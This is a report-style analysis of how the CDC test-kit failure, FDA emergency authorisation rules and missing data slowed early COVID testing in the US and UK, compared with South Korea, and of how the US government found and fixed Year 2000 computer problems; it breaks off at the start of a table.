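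An independent check alone would not have been enough, because the CDC learned of the fault quickly anyway and lost far more time finding a remedy. It needed someone in charge of all three laboratories to find one, but nobody had that role. The laboratories belonged to two different centres, and the agency-wide emergency structure left out the Core laboratory. When Timothy Stenzel, the FDA's head of diagnostic tests, visited in late February, he complained that nobody could take him through the whole process.

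### Whether the small laboratory took the blame

BuzzFeed News obtained the lawyers' interview notes and in December 2021 published a more sympathetic account of the respiratory virus laboratory. The laboratory had nine staff, only three of them full-time, and its funding was about a hundredth of what the CDC spent preparing for pandemic flu. The lawyers' three-page summary identified the laboratory as the likely source of contamination, but did not explain why the agency had relied on such a small laboratory for the whole country's test, or why there was no backup test. BuzzFeed News' *The CDC Blames Contamination And Design Flaws* points out that Lee and colleagues also did not ask why officials had relied on the CDC's own laboratories instead of commercial manufacturers.

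The stronger criticism of the CDC is that it had no backup test. On 16 January the World Health Organization published instructions for a German test that dozens of countries later used. CDC officials told the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee that switching to it would have saved little if any time, because nobody had begun to seek FDA approval for it. That was a fair reason to keep working on their own test in January, but a poor reason not to prepare the German one as a reserve, particularly since the CDC's test for MERS, a related virus, was initially contaminated after the laboratory took the same risk with its positive controls.

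The CDC moved Lindstrom to another job. He complained of retaliation to the Office of Special Counsel, which protects federal whistleblowers, and the office found that the CDC could support its decision. NPR reported that the CDC had also in effect removed all the leaders of the division above him.

His superiors had given him too few people, too little space and no independent checker, and he had warned them in writing about the staffing three weeks before the kits shipped. That does not excuse releasing the kits after a failed check. The official responsible for the laboratory effort told the CDC Advisory Committee to the Director that she had no authority to oversee the test's development and learned of the failed check only months later.

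## How approval rules and missing data slowed COVID testing

When the CDC's test kits failed in February 2020, other American laboratories were able to make their own PCR tests, but FDA rules kept nearly all of them from testing patients. For weeks, officials did not know how little testing was going on. By May, 245 laboratories had told the FDA that they were making their own tests.

### Emergency use authorisation

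Normally, the FDA approves a test only when it has "reasonable assurance" that the test is safe and effective. Since 2004 it has also been able to issue an emergency use authorisation, which requires only a reasonable belief that a product may be effective.

Before the FDA can authorise a test for emergency use, the health secretary must determine that an emergency threatens national security or Americans' health, and declare that it justifies emergency authorisations for that type of product. For COVID tests he did this on 4 February 2020, four days after declaring a public health emergency under a different law. The test's developer then *validates* it by running it on samples that do and don't contain the virus and counting the errors. The FDA reviews the results and considers whether the disease is serious, whether the test may work, whether its likely benefits outweigh its risks, and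 whether an adequate approved alternative exists. If the FDA authorises the test, it attaches conditions. For example, the developer must report suspected false results and ask permission before changing anything. This is why the CDC needed the FDA's agreement before laboratories could stop using the faulty N3 component.

The FDA can complete all this quickly, as its one-day review of the CDC's kit showed.

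The declaration meant that hospitals and universities needed federal permission to use COVID tests they had developed. Their laboratories often make tests for their own patients. The FDA had long said that it could regulate these tests but mostly chose not to, so a laboratory certified for complex work could validate a new test and start using it. During a declared emergency, however, the FDA expected laboratories to apply for authorisation first, because it thought errors would do more harm in an emergency. Amesh Adalja of Johns Hopkins University told The Japan Times (2020) that the declaration had made the process easier for vaccines and antiviral drugs while adding regulation for tests.

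Lawyers disagree about whether the FDA had this power. Evans and Clayton (2020), writing in the *Yale Law Journal*'s online forum, call it an "asserted" authority. In *Lessons From COVID-19*, a report for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Sluzala and Haislmaier (2022) blame an ambiguous statute and rigid rules for holding laboratories back. In August 2020 the health department itself decided that the FDA could not demand review of these tests without first making a formal rule. Pew Charitable Trusts' *COVID-19 Tests Highlight Need for Strengthened FDA Oversight and Diagnostics Legislation* (2021) criticised that decision and asked Congress to give the FDA clear powers. The FDA later made a rule covering laboratories' own tests, but a federal court in Texas struck it down in March 2025, five years after laboratories had needed an answer.

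### A laboratory in Seattle

Alex Greninger, assistant director of the University of Washington's virology laboratory, began working on a test in January, when Chinese scientists published the genome. The science took about two weeks, according to University of Washington Magazine's *Taking aim*. But patients at the university's own hospital had to wait days while their doctors sent swabs to the local public health department.

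Greninger applied for authorisation on 18 February, according to GQ's *The Infuriating Story of How the Government Stalled Coronavirus Testing* (2020). He had emailed his application, but the FDA also wanted a paper copy by post, with the files on a CD or thumb drive (HHV-6 Foundation's *University of Washington's Clinical Laboratory in the News*). The FDA dropped this long-standing paper requirement that month. Meanwhile, his laboratory partly got round the authorisation rule by testing samples that the university's hospitals had collected for research. One sample revealed one of the country's first known cases caught in the community, according to Dark Daily, a newsletter for laboratory managers.

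From 29 February, the day officials confirmed the first American death, in Washington state, the FDA let laboratories certified for complex testing start testing patients once they had validated their test and notified the agency by email. They then had 15 business days to send in a full application. The University of Washington was soon testing hundreds of samples a day and expected to be able to handle up to 5,000 eventually (Fred Hutch's *UW Medicine deploys new, and needed, test for coronavirus* (2020)). By 11 March it had run nearly 3,000 tests and found almost 270 infections (KFF Health News' *How Intrepid Lab Sleuths Ramped Up Tests As Coronavirus Closed In*).

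The application had been with the FDA for only 11 days when the rule changed. More of the delay came before 18 February, and the FDA was only partly to blame. Developers needed samples of the virus to validate a test, and most could not easily get any until the second half of March. Many laboratories did not know they could apply. Public health laboratories had seen little point in applying because the CDC "always had them covered", according to Scott Becker, the head of their association, who called the arrangement a single point of failure (The Columbian, 2020). The watchdog group POGO reported that Robert Lanciotti, a CDC scientist, had warned years earlier against centralising early testing at the agency.

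A few laboratories were ready sooner and still had to wait. Stanford's had validated its test as well as it could, but the authorisation requirement stalled it (AAMC, the Association of American Medical Colleges).

### What the FDA did not know

In *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies To Address the Need* (2022), the US health department's Office of Inspector General (HHS OIG) examined the FDA's role in COVID testing. Its staff read FDA documents, interviewed officials and surveyed test developers, 237 of whom replied. They did not independently check what the FDA or the developers told them.

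The inspector general found that the FDA had not known how little testing was going on. The agency dealt with the organisations that developed tests and not with the laboratories that used them, so it assumed that dozens of public health laboratories were running the CDC's test. Press reports suggested otherwise. On 21 February, 17 days after authorising the test, the FDA asked the CDC and learned that only seven were running it. The CDC added that those seven and its own laboratory in Atlanta were meeting the country's needs. On 24 February Becker's association wrote to the FDA's commissioner, Stephen Hahn, asking him to let its members use their own tests. He replied on 26 February that the FDA would approve outside tests quickly if they were accurate enough, and the agency changed the rule on 29 February. If the FDA had spoken to the association by telephone every week from early February,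 it would probably have learned of the problem at least a week sooner.

The FDA could not supply a backup test itself, because it had no authority to order one and could authorise one only if somebody applied.

The FDA then received more applications than it could handle. Its microbiology reviewers normally process about 100 test applications a year. From March to May 2020 they received more than 100 a month on top of their usual work, and one lead reviewer estimated that four in five needed revision. Experienced developers did much better. Of those who had been through both an emergency authorisation and an ordinary approval, 20 of 22 got their first COVID test authorised, compared with 64 of 159 developers with no experience. The FDA brought in staff from its other centres and hired some from outside, but waited until May to start prioritising the most useful applications. The inspector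 general recommended that the FDA prepare templates for future applications in advance and consider certifying good laboratories before an emergency, so that they could start testing at once.

### Whether a bad test is worse than none

Hahn defended the FDA's caution by saying that "wildly inaccurate" results would be worse than no tests. FDA officials also argued, in *Covid-19 Molecular Diagnostic Testing*, that a few well-validated tests on common high-volume machines would work better in a large outbreak than many separate tests.

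Some of what happened next supported his view. Seven laboratories began testing under the new policy in its first week. One later withdrew its test because of contamination, and three others had problems with design or validation. The FDA later found such problems in 82 of 125 applications from laboratories. The problems were worse with antibody tests, which show a past infection. On 16 March the FDA let companies sell these tests without any authorisation, and by the end of April 164 were on the market, some with false claims that they could diagnose a current infection. The FDA began demanding applications in May, and by November it had removed 167 antibody tests from its list of permitted tests. Its officials have since called the March policy flawed.

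Antibody tests are poor evidence against the change of 29 February, though, since they were used for a different purpose and under a much looser policy. The figure of 82 out of 125 is also hard to interpret, because a laboratory that tried its test on too few samples has a validation problem even if its results are right. The inspector general could not say how many patients got wrong results.

The harm from false positives also depends on who takes the test. Suppose a test finds 95 percent of infections and wrongly flags 1 percent of healthy people. If 10,000 people take it and 10 are infected, it finds 9 or 10 of them and wrongly flags about 100 others, so more than nine in ten positives are false. If 9 percent are infected, roughly the share testing positive in Seattle, it finds 855 of the 900 infected people and wrongly flags 91 others, so about one positive in ten is false. Hahn's warning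 applies best to mass screening of healthy people. In February doctors mostly wanted to test sick patients, who often had a high chance of infection. A laboratory could also send its first positives elsewhere for confirmation, and the FDA could have made that a condition of early use.

### How South Korea used the same kind of power

South Korea detected its first case on the same day as the United States and also required emergency authorisation for new tests. It had learned from a 2015 MERS outbreak that infected 186 people, killed 38 and put about 17,000 into quarantine. The public harshly criticised the government for reacting slowly, and officials had no way at the time to approve an unlicensed test in an emergency. The government then changed the law to allow this, gave its disease control agency more authority and invested heavily in biotechnology. Choi reports in *New Coronavirus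 Testing at Private Hospitals from the 7th* that officials first used the new power in 2016, for MERS and Zika tests.

On 27 January 2020, when South Korea had four known cases, its health officials called representatives of more than 20 companies to a meeting at Seoul's main railway station. They said they needed a test immediately and promised to approve it quickly. They also published the test method, which saved the companies time. Once laboratories began testing, the government rechecked some of their early results against its own. Lee Hyuk-min, who headed the coronavirus task force of the country's laboratory medicine society, acknowledged that a kit approved in a week is not as good as one that has gone through a year of trials.

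| 2020 | South Korea | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 4 February | First company kit authorised | CDC kit authorised |
| 7–8 February | Kits go to about 50 hospitals | Laboratories report that the CDC kit is faulty |
| 12 February | Second company kit authorised | 26 laboratories have trouble with the CDC kit |
| 27–29 February | Third and fourth company kits authorised | New York State's test authorised; rule change for other laboratories |
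| Mid-March, total so far | Over 290,000 people tested | About 60,000 tests run |
| Late March, per day | About 10,000 tests | Almost 100,000 tests |

Most of the Korean dates come from the Ministry of Food and Drug Safety's *K-Quarantine Testing Reagents in the Post-Corona Era* (2020), and the mid-March totals come from The Japan Times. The Korean daily figure, which covers about 90 laboratories, comes from Inquirer News' *Experience from MERS made Korea’s COVID-19 test kits possible* (2020), and the American daily figure comes from RAPS's *FDA Points to Slow Deployment of Commercial Tests* (2020).

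By mid-March, South Korea had tested about 30 times as many people per head as the United States. By the end of March, the United States was testing more people per head each day, about 0.30 per thousand against South Korea's 0.19. But the US epidemic was far larger by then, and earlier tests would have been more useful.

The size of the United States explains little of the gap. A large country needs more tests but also has more laboratories, and size doesn't explain why the country had only one authorised test for 25 days.

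Industry is a better explanation. Korean firms had benefited from the investment after MERS, and Korea Biomedical Review reports that they credited the emergency approval system for their speed. American companies had the skill, and the FDA knew of many that were interested in developing a test in January and February, but they hesitated to spend money on a test for a disease that might disappear. Few used the later policy that let manufacturers sell tests before review. One that did found that insurers would not pay for its test. Authorisation also gave developers some legal protection. Korean officials had reduced the commercial risk by saying in January that they wanted the tests and would approve them quickly.

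Luck helped Korea too, because its first company kit worked, unlike the CDC's. But if the Korean kit had failed, a second would have arrived eight days later. Korea also had a concentrated outbreak in a church in the city of Daegu, which officials could trace through the church's membership. By 10 March they had tested almost all of its 10,000 or so local members, and about 40 percent were positive. Infections scattered among strangers would have been harder to find, but officials still needed plenty of tests to cover the whole congregation. Because Korea traced contacts and isolated the people it found, its success can't show how many infections testing alone prevented.

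Data on emergency department visits can reveal a large outbreak, but doctors need to test individual patients to find the first few hundred cases. Some of those patients were in Seattle, and the local laboratory could not report results to them. The CDC's director, Robert Redfield, denied that the shortage had hidden the epidemic from the United States, saying in May 2020, "We were never blind". He cited a CDC study that found too little disease before 28 February to show up in the surveillance of emergency department visits. The study is weak support for his claim because that surveillance is poorly suited to finding the first cases.

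### Why nobody could count American tests

Officials also had trouble finding out how many tests the United States had run. The CDC knew its own total, and public health laboratories reported to it, but the hospitals and companies that started testing in March had no general duty to do so. Each state decides which results laboratories must report, and states pass data to the CDC voluntarily. Many state rules covered only positive results because they were meant to find sick people. Without the negatives, officials could not calculate the share of tests that were positive, and a high share is one of the best signs that a place is missing cases. On 2 March the CDC stopped publishing a national count of people tested.

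That week two journalists at *The Atlantic*, Alexis Madrigal and Robinson Meyer, contacted health departments in every state and could confirm tests for fewer than 2,000 people nationwide. On 7 March they joined Jeff Hammerbacher, a data scientist who had been keeping a similar spreadsheet, and started the COVID Tracking Project. Every day volunteers, eventually hundreds of them, copied figures for tests, cases, people in hospital and deaths from each state's website, and others checked the entries before publication. For months the project's data was the most complete national record of testing, and federal agencies used it.

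The volunteers could collect only what states chose to publish, and some states counted people tested while others counted swabs. If 1,000 people give 1,500 swabs and 100 people test positive once each, the positive share is 10 percent of people but 6.7 percent of swabs. Some states also added antibody tests to their totals, and in May the CDC admitted that it had done the same. The volunteers could note these differences but could not make a state change its method.

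On 27 March 2020, Congress required every laboratory to report its COVID test results to the health secretary. The department issued detailed instructions in June, which took effect on 1 August. The duty lasted only as long as the emergency declaration, which ended in May 2023. The Tracking Project stopped collecting data on 7 March 2021, when its organisers judged that the government could do the job. For most of the first five months, the problem was a missing legal power, which more analysts at the CDC could not have fixed.

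### Britain's testing and its data

British government scientists had a reliable COVID test in January 2020, but the country ran short of laboratories. In mid-March, officials stopped testing people with symptoms in the community and kept the tests mainly for hospital patients. The 18 February minutes of the government's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) recorded that the public health agency could trace contacts for only five new cases a week, perhaps rising to 50.

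The health secretary, Matt Hancock, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that the country could not expand testing or contact tracing to an industrial scale and had to build both. The first of the large new "Lighthouse" laboratories was set up on 9 April 2020, four weeks after community testing stopped. By then a worldwide shortage of reagents was also limiting the work, according to a witness statement to the inquiry. Countries that had bought supplies in February probably had less difficulty.

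The Inquiry published its findings on testing on 19 November 2026 in its seventh module report (UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2026)). It blamed the halt on a lack of coordinated laboratory capacity, as Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry* reports, and found that the pause left policymakers with little information about how the virus was spreading. It also criticised the lack of money and practical help for people told to isolate. A positive result does little good if the person can't afford to stay at home.

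With no community testing, the government's advisers depended on out-of-date hospital data. Some cases took up to three weeks to reach the database, according to Briefly's *UK Covid-19 pandemic surveillance was weeks out of date*, a summary of the Inquiry's 2025 report. John Edmunds, an epidemiologist who advised the government, told the Inquiry that new cases on a given day might reflect infections from two weeks earlier. At the rate cases were growing in England before the lockdown, two-week-old figures would have been too low by a factor of about 15. The advisers assumed slower growth, so even if they had remembered how old the figures were, they would have multiplied them by only four to seven and still underestimated the epidemic.

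The prime minister's office had no better system. His chief adviser, Dominic Cummings, told a parliamentary committee in May 2021 that in mid-March 2020 he had copied hospital figures onto a whiteboard as the head of the health service read them out, and had worked out the doublings on his phone. Ben Warner, a data scientist in Downing Street, helped replace this with a daily dashboard. Later in 2020 the office set up a permanent data science team, known as 10DS. The team could get figures from many departments to the prime minister within a day and had people who could question them, though it could not have produced data that nobody was collecting.

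The Inquiry's 2025 report found that limited testing and weak surveillance had kept decision makers from seeing how far the virus had spread (UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*). Its chair, Heather Hallett, still called February 2020 "a lost month", because advisers already knew that the virus had left China and was causing more serious illness there than official reports indicated (Hallett, in *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance*). That knowledge was enough to justify building laboratories, even without reliable British case numbers.

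Ministers were slow to act the following autumn even though, Hallett says, data flows were much better by then, testing had expanded and governments had ample warning that infections were rising. She thinks a short lockdown in September or early October might have made England's second national lockdown, which began on 5 November, shorter or even unnecessary. That judgement depends on estimates of what would have happened otherwise, and in February 2026 the head of the statistics regulator wrote to the Inquiry about how its report had presented modelling. The dates are not in dispute, however, and ministers could see the second wave coming several weeks before they acted.

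## How governments found and fixed failing computers before 2000

Officials had years rather than weeks to prepare their computers for the year 2000, but at first they did not know which ones would fail, or even how many they had.

### The two-digit year

Suppose a pension system stores years as two digits and calculates age by subtracting the year of birth from the current year. For someone born in 1930, the calculation in 1999 is 99 − 30 = 69. In 2000 it is 00 − 30 = −30. One program might reject the claim because the age is negative. Another might drop the minus sign, treat the pensioner as a 30-year-old and stop the payments. The second fault is worse because it produces no error message.

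Programs that worked with future dates began failing before 2000. GAO told Congress in March 1998 that a Defense Logistics Agency system had miscalculated a date and wrongly deactivated 90,000 items of military stock, which took staff 400 hours to correct. Leap years caused a separate problem. The year 2000 was a leap year but 1900 was not, so a computer that read 00 as 1900 had no 29 February.

The most thorough repair was to store all four digits of the year, but programmers then had to change every stored date and every program that used one. A quicker method, called windowing, left the stored dates unchanged and added a rule for reading them, for example that 00 to 29 means 2000 to 2029 and 30 to 99 means 1930 to 1999. Under that rule a pensioner born in 1925 appears to be born in 2025, so each system needed its own cut-off. Two systems with different cut-offs could also read the same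 date differently, with "40" meaning 1940 under a cut-off of 30 and 2040 under a cut-off of 50. The crudest method was to set the computer's clock back to an earlier year, which kept it running but only postponed the repair.

### Five stages

The work was not difficult for a competent programmer, but there were many programs to fix, some of them 25 years old, badly documented and written in obsolete languages. At the front of its 1997 guide for agencies, GAO quoted an industry analyst who had said in 1996, "The year 2000 is not rocket science." GAO divided the work into five stages.

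| Stage | What the agency did |
|---|---|
| Awareness | Explained the problem to its leaders, appointed a manager and set up a Y2K office |
| Assessment | Listed every system, ranked them, and decided which to repair, replace or drop |
| Renovation | Changed or replaced the programs and their links to other systems |
| Validation | Tested the results |
| Implementation | Put the repaired systems into daily use, with a fallback if outside data failed to arrive |

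During assessment, staff listed the agency's systems. For each one, they recorded which part of the agency's work depended on it, who owned it, which other systems it exchanged data with, and whether the agency still had the source code, the program's text as its programmers wrote it. If the source code was missing, the agency could not repair the program and had to replace it. Staff then ranked the systems by how much harm a failure would do and how soon it would happen.

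John Koskinen, who ran the president's Y2K council, said that no federal agency had a complete inventory of its information technology before Y2K, according to GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000). Making these inventories took longer than GAO wanted. GAO expected agencies to finish renovation by mid-1998, but by the end of August 1997 only 12 of the 24 largest had finished assessment. The other 12 accounted for about 70 percent of the expected cost. The Air Force spent over 45 percent of its available time on the first two stages, although the consultancy Gartner advised spending no more than about a quarter.

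Testing the repairs needed the most care, because a repair can introduce new faults. Programmers tested each piece of software alone, then with related pieces, then as part of the whole system, and finally with live data. Agencies also had to test chains of systems that belonged to different owners. A benefit payment, for instance, might pass from the veterans' department through the Treasury to a bank, and an error in any of their systems could stop it.

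### What the quarterly reports measured

From May 1997, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) required the large agencies to report every quarter on their "mission-critical" systems, the ones their main work depended on.

| Date | Mission-critical systems reported ready |
|---|---|
| May 1997 | 21% |
| August 1997 | 19% |
| February 1998 | 35% |
| August 1998 | 50% |
| February 1999 | 79% |
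| March 1999 | 92% |
| October 1999 | 99% |
| December 1999 | 99.9% |

GAO was so worried in March 1998 because the share of systems that were ready had risen by only 14 points in nine months. At that rate, it would have risen by another 34 points in the remaining 22 months, leaving about three systems in ten unready on January 1, 2000. Instead, the pace more than doubled over the following year.

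The figures had weaknesses because agencies graded themselves and OMB did not at first define what an agency had to do to finish a stage. The health department reported that 54 systems run by contractors for Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, were ready at the end of 1998. An independent checker found serious problems, and GAO concluded that none of the 54 was ready. They made up less than 1 percent of the list, so the error hardly changed the national figure, but they processed Medicare claims. GAO could not always check agencies' claims. An official at the General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and supplies, said 70 percent of data exchanges between federal agencies and the states were ready, but the agency would not let GAO see the database.

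The list of critical systems also shrank. In February 1998 about 2,500 systems were ready, and agencies still had to repair over 3,500 and replace over 1,100, which implies a list of at least 7,000. By December 1999 the list had 6,175 systems, of which 6,167 were ready, according to OMB's *Progress on Year 2000 Conversion* (1999). Agencies had presumably retired some systems and decided that others were not critical. Even so, most of the improvement was real, because the number of ready systems had more than doubled.

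The work cost the federal government an estimated $8.38 billion from fiscal year 1996 through fiscal year 2000. Agencies spent $65 million in 1996, $815 million in 1997 and $4.1 billion in 1999. The Defense Department accounted for $3.6 billion of the total.

### Who could make agencies act

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) had the most power over agencies because it controlled their budget requests and could set deadlines. It sorted them into three groups by progress, required monthly reports from the slower two, and moved up the deadline for putting repaired systems into use from November 1999 to March 1999. Thirteen of the 24 large agencies met the March deadline. In October 1998 Congress added $3.35 billion in emergency funding, which agencies could spend only with White House approval, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Year 2000 Computer Problem*.

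Congress applied pressure mainly through publicity. It held its first Y2K hearing in April 1996 and more than 100 over four years. A House subcommittee under Stephen Horn, a California Republican, gave agencies school-style grades, and the Energy Department said these report cards got its senior managers' attention. GAO supplied much of the evidence, in over 160 reports and testimonies. It could not order agencies to act, but an agency that ignored it had to explain itself at the next hearing. In January 1998 GAO found that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control, had an incomplete inventory, no overall repair strategy and no one centrally in charge. The FAA set up a strong programme office, and by September 1999 GAO judged its progress excellent.

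In November 1997 Senator Robert Bennett, a Utah Republican, asked President Clinton for a Y2K "czar", and in February 1998 Clinton created the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion. Its chairman, John Koskinen, had been OMB's deputy director for management until the previous July (Koskinen 1998, *Press Briefing by John Koskinen*). Each department sent one representative to the council. Clinton's order let Koskinen oversee agencies, speak for the government and coordinate with states and industries, but OMB's director controlled the civilian emergency money, and Koskinen had no power over private companies. He relied mostly on persuasion. He held summits with state officials, joined monthly calls with them and published a quarterly assessment of each industry. When an agency lagged, he could bring in someone more powerful, and he and the vice president met the heads of the agencies that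 OMB thought were doing worst.

Agencies also needed programmers who knew old languages, many of whom had retired. From early 1998 the government's personnel office let agencies rehire retired staff without the usual cut in their pay or military pension. It also allowed bonuses of up to 10 percent, or 25 percent with its approval, to retain groups of specialists. The Treasury said these incentives largely solved a serious staffing problem at the tax service. OMB said new software tools that found and fixed date faults automatically had ended fears of a programmer shortage.

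Nobody can say how much the council, the new deadlines, the emergency money and the staffing rules each contributed to the faster progress after February 1998, because they all arrived within about a year. The emergency money came too late to have started the faster progress, since half the systems were ready by August 1998. The government was also slow to decide which services mattered most. GAO asked for national priorities in April 1998, but OMB did not name its 42 high-impact programmes, such as food stamps and Medicare, until March 1999.

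### Banks and everyone else

How much officials knew about an industry outside government depended on whether someone had the right to inspect it. In June 1996, federal bank regulators first urged banks to list and rank their systems. Examiners then visited banks, rated their Y2K work and could take enforcement action against those that fell behind. By early 1999, about 95 percent of the institutions examined were rated satisfactory and fewer than 1 percent unsatisfactory, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*. Regulators kept each bank's rating confidential, as the law required, although senators warned them that secrecy could cause a panic.

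Most other industries filled in surveys, if they did anything.

| Industry | How officials found out | What they knew by spring 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | Examinations on site | About 95% satisfactory |
| Insurers | Mostly the companies' own reports, which state regulators began checking late | Generally on track |
| Electricity companies | Survey | On average 44% through repair and testing in November 1998 |
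| Airports | GAO survey | 334 of 413 replied; a third of those expected to be ready by the end of June |
| Drug firms supplying veterans' hospitals | Government survey | 52% replied; 32% of those were ready |
| Local police, shipping | No assessment available in January | Almost nothing |

The figures for drug firms show how little a survey can establish when many firms don't reply. If 52 percent of firms replied and 32 percent of those were ready, the share of all firms that were ready could have been anywhere from about 17 percent, if none of the firms that didn't reply were ready, to 65 percent, if all of them were. A bank examiner would have had a much narrower range of uncertainty. GAO suggested that, if voluntary surveys did not produce the information, the council consider asking for a law requiring companies to disclose their readiness.

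Regulators of listed companies had a disclosure rule, but they could not easily make companies disclose anything useful. The SEC insisted in 1997 that existing law required companies to report serious Y2K risks. A survey of the 250 largest listed companies in April 1998 found that nearly half had disclosed nothing, or too little to be useful. In February 1999, after a year of hearings, letters and interviews, the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem (1999) told colleagues that it could not predict what would happen on 1 January 2000 because "The data simply does not exist."

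### The 1998 disclosure law

Companies had legal reasons not to share what they knew about Year 2000 problems. A firm that told customers its product was safe could be sued if the product failed, and one that explained its repair method to another firm might be liable if the method missed something. Competitors also worried that sharing information could violate antitrust law, which forbids them to collude. One witness told senators that companies feared "leaving a smoking gun in the file". An estimate presented at a hearing in October 1997 was that American companies might face $1 trillion in total legal claims.

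In July 1998 the Justice Department said that competitors did not break antitrust law merely by sharing information to solve the Y2K problem. That October, Congress passed the Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act, which limited companies' liability for good-faith statements about Y2K and gave them some protection under antitrust law. A second law, in July 1999, set procedures and limits for lawsuits over Y2K failures, to encourage companies to fix faults before anyone sued.

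Koskinen's council credited the 1998 law with opening up discussion. Large telephone companies offered to share what they knew with smaller ones, and electricity companies began regional meetings on faulty chips, testing and emergency plans. This evidence comes from people who had wanted the law, and firms might have become more open anyway as the date approached. The law also let companies with bad news stay silent. But it dealt with a fear that more examiners or better surveys would not have removed, and it cost the government almost nothing.

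### Rollover night

In June 1999 President Clinton created an Information Coordination Center to gather reports over the New Year. Willemssen, who directed GAO's reviews of civilian agencies' computers and whose staff watched the centre in operation, describes its work in *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000). Agencies, states and industry groups sent in reports twice a day from 28 December to 7 January, and at once if anything important changed. They marked each service green for normal, yellow for reduced or red for seriously reduced.

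About 175 to 200 people staffed the centre, many senior enough to make decisions for their agencies. The Federal Emergency Management Agency collected reports from the states, and about 750 local governments sent their own. Eleven private organisations reported for industries such as electricity, airlines and telephones. The Defense Department used a secure line for its classified reports, and American embassies reported on other countries. The centre worked around the clock from 30 December to 3 January, according to Nextgov's *President's Y2K council disbands* (2000). A practice run in December had exposed problems, but the reporting generally worked. Staff could also check rumours. When a website claimed that a hospital's drug-dispensing system had failed, a health official at the centre asked the FDA, which investigated and found the claim false.

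The most serious federal failure came at midnight Greenwich time, seven in the evening in Washington, when a ground station that processed data from American intelligence satellites stopped working. The satellites were fine, and the military switched to backup procedures that handled its most urgent needs. The station was fully working again on 3 January.

At the same moment, the systems that warn pilots of dangerous wind changes failed at eight airports. Staff restarted them, which took between five minutes and just over two hours. The systems had no backup, so bad weather that evening could have made the failure dangerous. In the first week of January, a bank's software fault delayed at least $50 million of Medicare payments by a day, and contractors sent the bank computer disks by overnight post until the bank fixed the fault. At the Oak Ridge nuclear site, a test showed that one part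 of the system for tracking nuclear material was writing four-digit years while another part still expected two.

The centre saw only what people chose to report. Companies had no duty to report failures, and Koskinen said on 3 January that some were probably having "computer glitches and not reporting it to us". Information from abroad was worse. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, found that 32 countries, including Britain, Germany and Australia, had reported no incidents on the official international website, although reliable news services had reported incidents in those countries.

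The government did not keep most of these arrangements. The council closed at the end of March 2000, after checking that the leap day had passed safely. GAO warned that nobody had since given computer problems the same attention across government, and urged Congress to create a federal chief information officer. In December 2002 Congress instead set up an office for electronic government inside OMB with many of the same duties, and GAO accepted this as largely meeting its request.

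### Whether the work was needed

After the quiet New Year, sceptics had a strong case that those who prepared most had wasted much of their money, since those who did little also suffered little. The Commerce Department estimated that American government and business had spent about $100 billion. Italy, Spain and Russia had spent less per person, and many countries had started late. In October 1999 the State Department was worried enough to let embassy staff leave Russia, Belarus, Moldova and Ukraine, but none of the four had a major failure. Many small American firms had also waited to see what broke.

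The comparison doesn't account for differences in how much each country had to repair. American organisations used more computers and connected them more closely than organisations in most other countries did. In places with less automation, staff could often work by hand. A power station in Kazakhstan that could not afford new systems ran part of its operation manually from 1 January, with 250 devices to control on each generating unit.

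Countries that started late also did more than outsiders noticed. Koskinen recalled that about 120 countries sent delegates to a United Nations meeting in December 1998, and that perhaps half of them did not know why they were there. By the next meeting, in June 1999, nearly all of more than 170 countries had begun serious work. They could use software tools that early starters had paid for and learn from their experience, and many just set their computers' clocks back. This partly supports the sceptics, because it suggests that starting later could have achieved some of the same results for less money, but the tools would not have existed if nobody had started early.

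Bennett thought other countries had also had more trouble than they admitted. He told the Senate that people abroad "were simply embarrassed" and kept quiet, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*. That is plausible for small failures, but no country could have hidden a national blackout.

Horn offered a different defence in Computerworld's *U.S. Congress Backs Federal Efforts on Y2K* (2000). He said company boards would never have let their firms waste hundreds of millions of dollars, so the federal money was well spent too. This is weak evidence, because boards were also afraid of lawsuits and regulators, and many were hearing the same alarming forecasts. Bennett and Horn were both defending programmes they had spent years promoting.

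The systems that nobody repaired beforehand are better evidence. More than 7,000 small merchants had not installed an upgrade to their card-payment software, although the supplier said it had told them about it in February 1999. Their systems charged customers twice more than 470,000 times. By mid-February 2000, 872 organisations had sent Medicare contractors over 50,000 claims dated 1900 or 2099, and most of them had not upgraded their systems. The fault was clearly real, but by 19 January over 5,800 of the merchants had fixed their software, and the card companies soon reversed most of the duplicate charges. It may well have been sensible for a small shop to wait for the failure and then repair it.

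Waiting for systems to fail before fixing them would have been a much worse choice for a whole government, because the failures would have come at once. In May 1997 about 4,700 critical federal systems were not ready. Suppose only one in ten had failed seriously, and each had taken 400 hours to fix, as the military stock error did. The repairs would have needed 4,700 programmers who knew old software, working full time for a week, while tax, benefit and defence systems were down. Agencies would also have competed for those programmers with every company that had waited.

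The sceptics have a stronger case about embedded chips, the small processors inside lifts, traffic lights and medical equipment. In late 1998 experts expected 2 to 3 percent of them to fail, but tests in the last months of 1999 put the rate at 0.001 percent. The city government of Washington, D.C., had listed over 63,000 pieces of equipment that might contain such chips and ordered replacements for about 25,000. If each of the 63,000 contained a single chip, 1,260 to 1,890 would have failed at the expected rate, and fewer than one at the later rate.

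Officials could have learned this much earlier. If 2 percent of devices had been faulty, a random test of 500 would have had only about a 1 in 24,000 chance (0.98^500) of finding no faults. Faults might have clustered in a few models that a small sample missed, so hospitals and power companies would still have needed to check their most dangerous equipment. But a modest national test in 1997 could have saved cities like Washington from replacing thousands of machines that worked.

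## Which capacities changed the early decisions

Officials in the three crises usually had some of what they needed. In September 2008 the Federal Reserve had the power to lend to AIG, but nobody there had been monitoring the firm's cash. In 2020 the CDC had experienced virologists, but it gave the job of making test kits to a laboratory that did not normally make them. Lacking a capacity changed some decisions, but in other cases officials would probably have made the same choice with it.

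### Ten decisions

| Decision | What officials had | What they lacked | Would having it have changed the choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
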